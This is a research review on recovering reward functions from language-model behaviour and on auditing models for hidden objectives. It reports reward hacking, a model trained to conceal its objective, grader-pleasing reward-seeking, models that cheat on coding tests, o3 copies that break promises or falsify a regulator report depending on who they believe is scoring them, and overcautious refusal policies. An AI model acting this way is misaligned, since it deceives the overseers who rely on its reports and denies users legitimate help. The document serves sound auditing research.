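Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, inferred rewards from the behaviour of two very small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that they had trained to produce less toxic text. They used non-toxic outputs from the trained models as good examples and toxic outputs from the earlier versions as bad ones. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. These results are less surprising than they sound, because the examples used to infer the rewards were already sorted by toxicity.

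They then retrained the original models on the recovered rewards. The original training had reduced the smaller model's share of toxic outputs from 12.4% to 6.7%, and retraining with the recovered reward reduced it to 6.2%. For the larger model, the original training had reduced the share only from 23.7% to 22.2%, and retraining reduced it to 22.3%. The match for the larger model is weak evidence, because a reward with hardly any effect would also have come close.

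Joselowitz and colleagues saved the smaller model's recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of the saved versions classified text about equally well but gave different scores. Some gave non-toxic text high positive scores, while others gave toxic text strongly negative ones. The researchers suggest that these versions reflect different human preferences. But all eight came from the same data, and part of the difference in their scores would not affect a model trained with them, because that training depends only on the gaps between scores.

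### How IR³ reconstructs a reward

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a 7-billion-parameter policy. For each prompt, they drew one answer from the trained policy and four from the reference model. They trained a separate 98-million-parameter network to score all five and pick out the trained policy's answer.

The example in which agreement rises from 2% to about 13% shows why this recovers a reward. Suppose that the network sees one answer from each model, and that one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't. The agreeing answer came from the trained policy with probability

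(0.131 × 0.98) / (0.131 × 0.98 + 0.869 × 0.02) = 0.88

Under the logistic formula, a probability of 88% means the scores differ by 2. The true gap in reward was 1 and β was 0.5, so the network learns the reward divided by β. It needs only samples from the two models, not their probabilities. Beigi and colleagues prove that the result is unique up to a constant for each prompt, provided the trained policy is exactly the one the formula predicts.

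They tested this with five reward models that they could inspect: RM-HH, Ultra-RM, RM-Safe, HelpSteer2 and ArmoRM. They trained a Llama 2 policy on each one, reconstructed a reward from the policy's answers and compared it with the original. They also retrained the reference model on the reconstructed reward, using the same settings, and compared the resulting policy with the first.

| Reward model | Rank correlation of the rewards | Same choice within a pair | KL divergence between the policies | Loss in original reward | Win rate of retrained policy |
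|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 0.025 | 0.13 | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 0.021 | 0.06 | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 0.028 | 0.16 | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 0.023 | 0.10 | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM | 0.81 | 83.8% | 0.034 | 0.26 | 45.8% |

The loss is how much lower the original reward model scored the retrained policy's answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred those answers to the original policy's. The retrained and original policies scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

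Increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 sets of answers raised the rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, but doubling it to 100,000 brought no improvement. Making the network larger than 98 million parameters didn't help either. Beigi and colleagues suggest that the remaining limit is how much can be learned about the reward model from the policies' behaviour. A reward model can have preferences that the policy wasn't trained long enough to pick up, and no method that studies only the policy's answers could recover them.

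### How close the retrained policies were

The low KL divergences are less impressive when compared with the starting point. In a separate comparison of methods, the reference model's divergence from the trained policy was only 0.046 before any retraining, and retraining on the reconstructed reward cut it only by about half, to 0.024. The paper also reports some KL results inconsistently, giving the same value as 0.021 in one place and 0.21 in another.

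The other measures improved more. The score from the original reward model rose from 2.15 to 4.41, compared with 4.55 for the original policy, so retraining recovered about 94% of the improvement. The win rate rose from 18.2% to 48.1%. But a win rate near 50% shows only that GPT-4 found the two policies about equally good. One policy could agree too readily about medicine and the other about politics, and each might still win half the comparisons. To test a hypothesis about agreement, researchers would need to count agreeing answers from both policies on the same prompts.

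A method without a separate reward network came even closer. Beigi and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train the reference model to prefer the trained policy's answers to its own. The resulting policy had a win rate of 49.6% and scored 4.52. Researchers therefore don't need a reconstructed reward model to reproduce the behaviour, but having one has the advantage that they can examine it.

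### Splitting the reconstructed reward into features

Beigi and colleagues examined the reconstructed reward by training a sparse autoencoder on the network's last internal layer. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in that layer, so it also splits into contributions from the autoencoder's features. For example, an answer might gain 0.8 points from a feature for lists and lose 0.3 from one for repetition.

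They used this breakdown to study reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in a reward model instead of giving better answers. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 known examples. It flags any feature that raises the score on these examples and contributes at least two standard deviations more than usual. For a policy that wrote overlong answers, it flagged 22 features, which GPT-4o's descriptions grouped into wordiness, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. For an overcautious policy, it flagged 19, including stock refusals and hedging.

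Beigi and colleagues say the method finds these patterns without being told what to look for, though the examples of hacking that people must supply contain much of that information. They acknowledge that this makes the method less useful for problems nobody has anticipated. It is better suited to explaining a known problem, for instance by showing whether long answers score well because of their caveats or their lists.

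They also trained the overcautious policy further, with a penalty on the flagged features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that the features detect needless refusals, but, as with the earlier penalty on agreement, it doesn't show what the original reward model rewarded. The retraining results in the table don't test the features, because those policies learned from the whole reconstructed reward before anyone split it.

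### Reporting a range of possible rewards

IR³ returns one reward function, although others may fit the data almost as well. Bayesian methods instead start with a broad range of possible rewards, adjust the probability of each as data arrive, and report the resulting distribution. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to policies trained to avoid toxic text. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers a language model uses to represent an answer, and estimated a mean and a standard deviation for each weight.

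Bou and colleagues divided the data into five rounds and started each round from the result of the previous one. Compared with a single-round version, this reduced the distribution's log-determinant, which measures its total spread on a logarithmic scale, from −196 to −897. Accuracy at picking the trained policy's answer stayed at about 75%. They interpret the reduction as evidence that their procedure resolves ambiguity about the reward. However, exact Bayesian inference gives the same distribution whether data arrive together or in five batches, so the reduction must come from additional data or from the approximations they used.

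One of those approximations treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others, which can hide the ambiguity between warmth and agreement. In the earlier pairs, one answer is both warm and agreeing and the other is neither. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, and these pairs determine the sum of the two weights to within about 0.1, the standard deviation for agreement should still be about 0.7, because the pairs contain no information about how the sum divides. The approximation would give about 0.1, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the data had measured the value of agreement precisely.

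The reported uncertainty can still serve as a warning about relying on an output's score. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the reward's variance distinguished the affected outputs from normal ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where guessing scores 0.5. A toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58. The variance also correlated at 0.989 with how far an output was from the training data. This correlation follows almost directly from the method, because the variance of a weighted sum grows as its inputs move away from their average. A high variance therefore means that an output is unlike those used to infer the reward.

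Retraining gave the clearest evidence that the later rounds were better. A policy trained on the first-round reward learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Policies trained on the rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text and became less toxic at about the same rate as one trained on the original reward. Retraining can expose a bad reconstruction because it pushes the policy towards answers that neither original model would have given.

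Bou and colleagues list several limitations, including the simple form of the reward and the small size of the models. Another limitation for studying sycophancy is that their reward depends only on the answer, not the prompt, so it cannot represent agreement with a user. The rewards that Joselowitz and colleagues recovered have the same limitation.

### What a successful reconstruction shows

If a policy trained on the recovered reward behaves like the original on the tested prompts, that reward is enough to produce the behaviour from that starting model. Other rewards may produce it too. Economists face a similar limit when they infer preferences from choices. *Can we learn much by studying the behaviour of RL policies?*, a question posted to an online forum, notes that behaviour can show that a policy acts as if it followed a utility function, but not how the policy works inside.

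Suppose that a reward model gives an extra point for warmth, and that the reference model's warm answers are exactly the 2% that agree with mistaken users. An inverse method could just as easily conclude that the point is for agreement. Retraining the same reference model on this reconstructed reward would raise agreement to 13%, as the real reward did, so the reconstruction would pass the test perfectly. The error would appear only with a different starting model. In the earlier example, where 10% of answers are warm and only half of the agreeing ones are, the reconstructed reward would raise agreement to 13%, while the real one would raise it to about 5%. A stronger version of the IR³ test would therefore train a second, different policy on the original and reconstructed rewards separately.

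Even without such a coincidence, a recovered reward can score new answers differently than the reward model does. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which take their scores from a language model's log-ratios. The researchers trained both kinds from the same six language models on the same preference data. The implicit ones relied more on the particular words in an answer, and usually did worse when the answers were paraphrased or translated. They did about as well or better on new subjects, such as mathematics and code. These implicit reward models learned directly from preferences, not from a policy trained on another reward model, but the results show that two reward functions trained from the same language model on the same data can score answers differently when the wording changes.

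Another of their experiments shows that a policy's answers can reveal less than its probabilities. They trained an implicit reward model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. It chose the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, yet the same language model never produced a correct route when asked for one. A method such as IR³, which uses only sampled answers, would have had no correct routes to learn from and could have missed a preference that the log-ratios showed clearly.

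Outsiders who can get probabilities from both models therefore don't have to wait for the policy to produce informative answers. They can write a cool answer that agrees with a mistaken user and a warm one that corrects the mistake, then compare the two log-ratios. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) argue for experiments of this general kind, using six case studies in which observation alone could not settle a question about an agent's behaviour. Because log-ratios can depend heavily on particular words, the comparison needs several paraphrases of each answer. If the cool, agreeing answers have the higher log-ratio in most wordings, a preference for warmth alone would not explain the result.

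## Experiments on models whose objective is known

Researchers can't check a method of inferring values on an ordinary assistant, because nobody knows what the assistant values. If two methods disagree about why an assistant flatters people, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Beigi and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training policies on reward models they could inspect. They knew what training had rewarded, but a policy can learn something else.

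Some researchers instead build a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known disposition, so that they can test methods of detecting it. This is hard because training can make a model behave in a chosen way on chosen prompts, but researchers have much less control over what it does on other prompts. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues say that a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective across many settings, including ones it never met in training. This definition concerns only behaviour. Similarly, "belief" here means only information that a model has picked up and that can affect its answers.

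### Two reasons for the same recipe

Suppose a reward model scores recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and training on it produces two policies that both put chocolate in lasagne. One has acquired a habit of adding chocolate. The other does whatever it believes reward models score highly, which it believes includes adding chocolate. Marks and colleagues call the second policy's objective reward-model sycophancy. It is a form of reward-seeking, a policy's tendency to do what it believes its grader rewards, whatever the user or developer wants. A grader is anything that scores a model's work, such as a reward model in training or an automatic marker in a test.

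Voters can differ in the same way. One person votes for a candidate because she likes him, and another because he is her party's nominee. They cast the same vote until the party nominates someone else.

Both policies will keep adding chocolate to recipes, so asking for more recipes won't distinguish them. They should behave differently once they learn of another supposed bias of reward models, for instance that answers score higher if they contain code blocks. The reward-seeking policy should start adding code blocks, while the policy with the chocolate habit should continue as before.

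### Fifty-two invented biases

Marks and colleagues built a reward-seeking model from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They made up 52 biases and had a language model write documents that described them as real flaws in the reward models used across the industry. In one document, a food blogger discusses a University of Oxford study that found reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. Another document reports that reward models prefer an unidiomatic way of naming variables in Python code. The Oxford study doesn't exist, but after training on these documents the model treated it as fact.

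So far the model had only learned about the biases. The researchers then reinforced 47 of them, first with about 70,000 written examples and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those 47 biases. To hold out the other five, they filtered out written examples in which any of the five could have applied, and they used a simulated reward model whose scores did not depend on them.

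The researchers measured how often the model acted on a bias when it had the chance, for example the share of its recipes that contained chocolate. Training on the documents alone hardly changed this rate. Reinforcing the 47 biases substantially raised the rate for those biases, as expected, but also for the five that the researchers had never reinforced.

The information in the documents contributed to the held-out behaviour. When the researchers repeated the reinforcement on a model that had not seen the documents, it showed much less of that behaviour, so the behaviour was not only a general oddness from learning 47 odd habits. But the held-out biases came from the same fictional study as the reinforced ones, so the model could have learned to do whatever that study listed, without any general tendency to do what reward models favour.

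A further experiment addressed this possibility. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a new bias that was not among the 52, and asked a question about a different article. In one case the model put figures about solar panels in a needless code block because another article had said that reward models favour them. For comparison, other prompts attributed the biases to groups such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, whose tastes a merely more suggestible model would also have followed. If the model used a code block in 30% of answers after reading about reward models and in 12% after reading about mathematicians (invented figures), the effect specific to reward models would be 18 percentage points. The measured difference was near zero in the original Claude and rose during the reinforcement stage.

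These results also show that a policy's behaviour can mislead someone studying its reward model. The finished model tended to end poems with a stanza about the poem itself, one of the held-out biases. It did this because of text it had been trained on, and such stanzas did not affect the reward model's score. Someone who inferred the reward model's preferences from this behaviour would wrongly conclude that it favoured these stanzas.

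### Four teams look for the objective

Marks and colleagues then asked four teams, who knew nothing about the objective, to investigate the model. The teams had to explain why it wrote the self-referential stanzas and list other behaviours with the same cause. A correct report had to attribute the stanzas to reward models' supposed biases and identify more than 90% of the 52 biases. The researchers had also trained the model not to reveal its objective when questioned, which may have made the task harder than with an ordinary model.

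Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, making the key discovery after 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers. It spent more than 70 researcher-hours, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause.

The successful teams all found the documents about the biases, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts they received. The fastest team found them with a sparse autoencoder, by looking for features that were active when the model processed a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour. Marks and colleagues at first took this as evidence that the tool had exposed hidden knowledge. Later they ran the same sentence through an ordinary semantic search, which did not use the model under investigation, and one of the documents was the 20th result. The team's success therefore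 shows that the data contained a written explanation, and is weaker evidence that anyone can read an objective from a model's internals. The autoencoder sometimes found relevant features when the search failed, such as when the input was just an example of the behaviour.

The fourth team was the most like an outsider studying a commercial assistant. It noticed many odd behaviours but could not rule out that developers had trained the model to produce each one directly. The other teams could check the training examples and see that some of the behaviours never appeared in them. Marks and colleagues point out that a model could show the same 52 behaviours for a different reason, so even a complete list would not have revealed the objective.

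The researchers are cautious about comparing the teams, which differed in size, experience and time spent. The documents stated the objective outright, whereas an ordinary model's objectives probably arise from many influences that no single text describes. The documents were also recognisable because the language model that wrote them reused the same fictional names, and one team found a document by searching for "Carlos Mendoza".

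### A public copy of the model

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, counting an answer as better if it acted on more of the reinforced biases.

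The rebuilt model also acted on held-out biases, so the original result doesn't depend on Claude or on one training method. But the behaviour spread less well to those biases when Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on high-scoring answers, without contrasting them with worse ones. Both methods encouraged the same behaviours, so knowing which behaviours training encouraged is not enough to predict whether a policy will become reward-seeking.

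Two methods of eliciting the objective with prompts had worked on the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, but they almost never worked on the Llama version. A sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model was more promising. One of its features was active both on the documents about the biases and at the points where the model acted on several quite different biases, such as quoting a country's population or recommending a film. A common internal cause would explain this better than a collection of separate habits. However, the feature was not specific to reward models. In the ordinary Llama model it was active mainly on scientific and technical text, and the researchers don't know whether an investigator who didn't already know the answer would have recognised its importance. Other researchers have since used the public model as a test, and *Split Personality Training*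 (2026) uses it as the main benchmark for a new method of revealing what a model knows.

### The grader gap

Marks and colleagues knew what their model believed because they had put the beliefs there. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, use the same idea to measure reward-seeking in models that were not built for the experiment. They change what a model believes about its grader and test whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

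Højmark and colleagues fine-tune the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers that describe the grader's preference as fact. The documents never show an AI system acting on the preference, since the model could then just imitate them. Stating the preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because capable models often recognise it as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

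Most of the experiments concern coding style choices that don't affect whether a program works, such as whether to build a list with a loop or in a single expression, called a comprehension. If a model learns that its grader prefers comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users want comprehensions, and be trying to help them.

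To separate these explanations, the researchers train two copies of the model on opposite sets of beliefs. In one copy, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and in the other the preferences are swapped. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, define the grader gap as

rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other party prefers the opposite − rate of f when the preferences are swapped

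where f is the feature, here comprehensions. The next table gives invented rates of comprehensions for three models that all started at 50%.

| What the model does | Told only that the grader prefers comprehensions | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 80% | 20% | +60 points |
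| Follows users, and assumes they share the grader's taste unless told otherwise | 80% | 20% | 80% | −60 points |
| Copies whatever style its documents praise | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

An experiment with only one belief would show the same rise in all three models. Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's distinguishes the models. It also cancels the effect of any general preference for comprehensions, which would raise the rate in both copies.

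This problem occurred in early experiments with a single belief, which used model organisms trained to please a particular party. The shift in style was about the same whichever party the documents described. One organism, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that a fictional European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. The researchers could see that the measurement had failed because they knew the organism's objective. With an ordinary model, they might have wrongly reported that it valued compliance with European law.

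For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate into log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the feature appears divided by the chance that it doesn't. This accounts for how little room a rate close to 100% has to rise. For example, rates of 70% and 30% differ by 40 percentage points and rates of 98% and 90% differ by only 8, but both pairs have a log-odds gap of 1.69.

The contrast can't remove every difference between the two parties' documents. The researchers matched the documents in length and number, but a model may still find it more believable that a grader checks coding style than that a company's executives do. That difference would widen the grader gap even in a model that has no special interest in its grader.

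### Checking the measure

Højmark and colleagues tested the contrastive measure on three organisms built from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please its grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measure correctly identified whom each organism was trained to please. For the organism trained to please its grader, the gap between grader and users on comprehensions was 81 percentage points.

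The results for the organism trained to please users were worse on three other sets of coding tasks, where it leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to the organism rather than the measure, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and training moved the organism towards users on all four sets. They also say that this organism had learned its disposition least well, since it named users as its priority on only 82% of direct questions, while the other two named their own parties on 94% and 99%. But its behaviour doesn't support that explanation, because in new scenarios where the parties' wishes conflicted, it sided with its own party 72% of the time, compared with 67% and 70% for the others. It is safer to conclude that the measure detects changes in a disposition more reliably than it ranks parties in a single model.

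A further check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. Averaged over comparisons with users, leadership and the fictional law, the grader gap on comprehensions was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned cheating, so a narrow habit of editing test files would not explain why these models also adopted the grader's coding style. This is encouraging, but the two models are not full model organisms. Redwood knew that they cheated, but the idea that cheating goes with a wider interest in the grader is itself a hypothesis, so the result supports that hypothesis and the measure together.

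Fine-tuning on the documents may also weaken the disposition that researchers want to measure. Before this fine-tuning, the three organisms followed their own parties in about 70% of test scenarios. Afterwards they did so in only 37% to 46%, though this was still about three times as often as they followed either of the other parties.

### A model's training from early to late

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the measure to four copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 versions of each copy and tested them on 14 sets of tasks. The versions covered all six pairs of four parties, with three coding styles and both directions of preference for each pair.

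The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early copy to the late one, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less. If the model had only become more responsive to anyone's stated preferences, those gaps would have grown too. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems and uneven elsewhere. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

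The researchers give a probability of 1.000 that the average gap grew in each comparison with the grader. This figure accounts for the limited number of answers they sampled, but not for variation between fine-tuning runs, because they ran each setting only once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. This narrow range is reassuring, but the runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so it probably understates the variation.

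A more serious rival explanation is that the gap grew because the late copy was better at recalling the invented preferences as it reasoned. It mentioned them in its reasoning more often than the early copy did, even when the two reasoned at similar length. The early copy could have had a small gap even if it was trying to please its grader, because it failed to recall what the grader liked. All the copies had learned the preferences, since they could state them correctly when asked directly. The researchers also recalculated the gaps using only answers in which the copy correctly recalled a preference in its reasoning, and the average gap still very probably grew. But on the ten sets of tasks added for this analysis, the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early copy's answers, too few to tell whether better recall explains the growth.

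How believable the model found the documents could also have changed during training. The researchers write that differences between the parties' documents can't explain a change from one saved copy of the model to another. That holds only if every copy finds the documents equally convincing, and a model with long experience of automatic graders might come to find the claims about graders more plausible. When the researchers asked early and late copies how realistic the documents seemed, the late copies rated them slightly less realistic, by a similar amount for every party. This is evidence against the explanation, though the researchers consider it weak.

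### Honesty that depends on the grader

Coding style has no moral importance, so Højmark and colleagues ran another experiment in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about honesty. The model had to complete a coding task with a tool that it could unlock only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One version of each saved copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the leadership demands honesty. The other version learned the reverse. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

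| Saved copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing made little difference. Believing that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour much more. An evaluator who saw only the 9% rate could have judged the model trustworthy, although its honesty depended on who it thought was scoring it. The pattern also appeared in a task where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to regulators.

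This experiment covered two saved copies and one pairing, the grader against the leadership. Unlike the coding experiments, it did not also compare pairs that excluded the grader, so some of the growth could reflect the model becoming more responsive to any documents about honesty.

### What this means for evidence about reward models

A policy's behaviour can match a reward model's scores because training reinforced that behaviour, or because the policy has learned what its graders like. In the earlier example, agreement with mistaken users rose from 2% to 13%, as the reward model's scores predicted. If training produced a habit of agreeing, reading that graders now penalise flattery should have little effect on the policy. If the policy is reward-seeking, reading this could sharply reduce agreement, even with the same reward model and no further training on its scores. Reading that graders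 now reward flattery could increase agreement.

Researchers could test this by applying the contrast to agreement. They would teach one copy of the assistant that reward models favour agreement while users want correction, and teach a second copy the reverse. If agreement is a habit, both copies would still agree in about 13% of their answers. If the assistant is seeking reward, the first copy might agree in 30% of its answers and the second in 3%.

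It is uncertain how much of this applies to ordinary assistants. Marks and colleagues' model aimed to satisfy reward models of the usual kind, trained on human preferences, but only because they taught it the biases and then rewarded it for acting on them. The evidence from o3's training is more natural, because nobody set out to make o3 reward-seeking. However, the grader in those documents was an automatic code checker, and the evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of prompts, so a model that follows its grader when writing code may not do so when giving marriage advice.

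Other companies' models show signs of similar awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. A model can be aware of its grader without that awareness guiding its behaviour, so this shows only that one condition for reward-seeking is present.

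If the contrast shows no gap in a new model, the result will be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the measure worked, and models often failed to use beliefs in complicated tasks that they could state when asked. In the promise-breaking task, for example, Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote the error-handling code that some of the documents recommended. The relevant preference appeared in its reasoning in only about 1% of samples from those runs, so the model may have failed to use the belief rather than been indifferent to its grader.

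## Tests that separate values from capability

Many results about what AI systems value could reflect either indifference or a lack of ability, as with Kimi K2.5's missing error-handling code. A reward model that scores a wrong answer above the right one may favour something about the wrong answer, such as its agreement with the user, or it may be unable to detect the error. A policy that never corrects users may have learned to avoid corrections, or it may lack the facts needed to make them.

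These explanations call for different remedies. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the reward model scores an agreeing answer above a correction. Developers could add training pairs in which labellers prefer a polite correction. That should help if the reward model has learned to favour agreement. It would help much less if the reward model lacks the information that Canberra is the capital, because training it on one fact wouldn't supply the others it is missing.

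### One behaviour, opposite goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies the most general form of this problem. It divides an agent into a reward function R, which is what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to work out both parts from it.

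Suppose an assistant always tells users that their false claims are true. It could be a competent agent that wants to agree with people. It could also be an agent that wants to correct people but always chooses the action that serves this goal worst. To express the second possibility, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

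(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The two minus signs cancel, so the agents behave identically in every situation, tested or not. More observation can't distinguish them, because the result already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. Other explanations fit the behaviour equally well.

| What the agent wants | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| To agree | Takes the best action for its goal | Agrees |
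| To correct | Takes the worst action for its goal | Agrees |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit, whatever its goal | Agrees |

Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity gives little reason to reject the explanation that an agent reliably defeats its own purposes, however far-fetched it seems. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. A short instruction to reverse two signs converts the competent agent's program into the self-defeating agent's, so the two programs have nearly the same length.

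Preferring short programs can even favour bad explanations. An explanation that treats behaviour as a fixed habit needs little more than a description of that behaviour, while a realistic account of a person also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

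The argument about signs is a proof if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts of people are more complex, and they support this with qualitative arguments. Even if the conjecture is wrong, we still can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

### Why reward models are easier to examine than people

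People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, and call these normative assumptions. For example, people might assume that someone who has practised a task usually does it better than chance. Such assumptions can't come from observed behaviour alone, but a few might be enough to make the rest of the inference possible.

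Developers of AI systems start with more information than this. They know that training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and they can check that the average reward rose, which rules out training that favours low-scoring answers. The trained policy may still have goals of its own, as the experiments on reward-seeking showed.

Anyone with access to a reward model can also test it directly, by giving it a prompt and an answer and reading the score. We learn about people's goals only through what they say and do, which depends on an unknown planner as well as on those goals. Training uses only the scores, so a developer can often predict a policy's behaviour without deciding whether a low score reflects disapproval or ignorance.

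Researchers need to know whether a reward model's error comes from its values or its capability when they want to repair the model or predict its scores on new prompts. Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model scores "Sydney" above "Canberra". If it does so because it rewards agreement, it should favour "Canberra" once the user stops mentioning Sydney. If it can't identify the right answer, removing the user's opinion won't help. These two hypotheses predict different scores on prompts that anyone can write, unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's two agents, which behave identically in every possible situation.

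Researchers can sometimes look inside a system as well. In an example from an appendix to the same paper, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and believe that she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell these motives apart by reading the code. The money-seeking version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above 50%, while the flattering version would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when it was below 50%.

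This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest. A neural network's internal numbers have no names, and Movva and colleagues found that researchers' descriptions of sparse autoencoder features are often inaccurate. Inspecting the network can therefore support one explanation over another, but it seldom settles the question without tests of the scores.

### Faulty rewards and faulty learning

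When a policy trained on a learned reward function fails at its task, the reward function may be wrong, or the policy may have learned badly from a good one. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives this ambiguity as a reason to examine the reward function directly.

In one experiment, Michaud and colleagues used a simple game in which a player moves across a grid to a goal square in one of two corners. The true rule gives one point when the player reaches the square. They trained a network to predict the points from images of the game, and its predictions were accurate, but it had learned to give a point whenever no goal square was visible. The two rules agree in normal play because the player hides the square by standing on it.

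The researchers confirmed this with handmade images. The network gave a score close to 1 when the image had no goal square, even though the player had reached no goal. It gave a score close to 0 when there were two goal squares and the player was on one of them, and a negative score when there were many goal squares.

Yet policies trained on the faulty reward function earned almost the same true reward as policies trained on the correct one, even in a version of the game with two goals. A policy's behaviour, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of whether its reward function is right. The fault would become serious if the game contained an object that removed every goal square, because the learned reward would lead the player to that object.

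A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported what they described as the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin after training, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

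The agent still avoided obstacles well, so this was not a general loss of ability. Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents separately, as failures of capability. They also calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would touch it by accident. Without this baseline, an observer could mistake accidental contact for pursuit of the coin.

A later experiment shows how much the baseline matters. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points does not show that the standard agent had learned the intended goal. It may have been better at avoiding monsters and lava, and an agent that survives longer runs into more coins.

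Even a skilled agent may lack the skill that a test requires. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place might not recognise it elsewhere. Dodging monsters shows that the agent can move around the level, but not that it can recognise a moved coin. Similarly, a reward model's high accuracy in mathematics doesn't show that it can recognise a false claim about history, so a check of capability has to use the same facts as the test of values.

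Training on more varied examples reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins placed throughout the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

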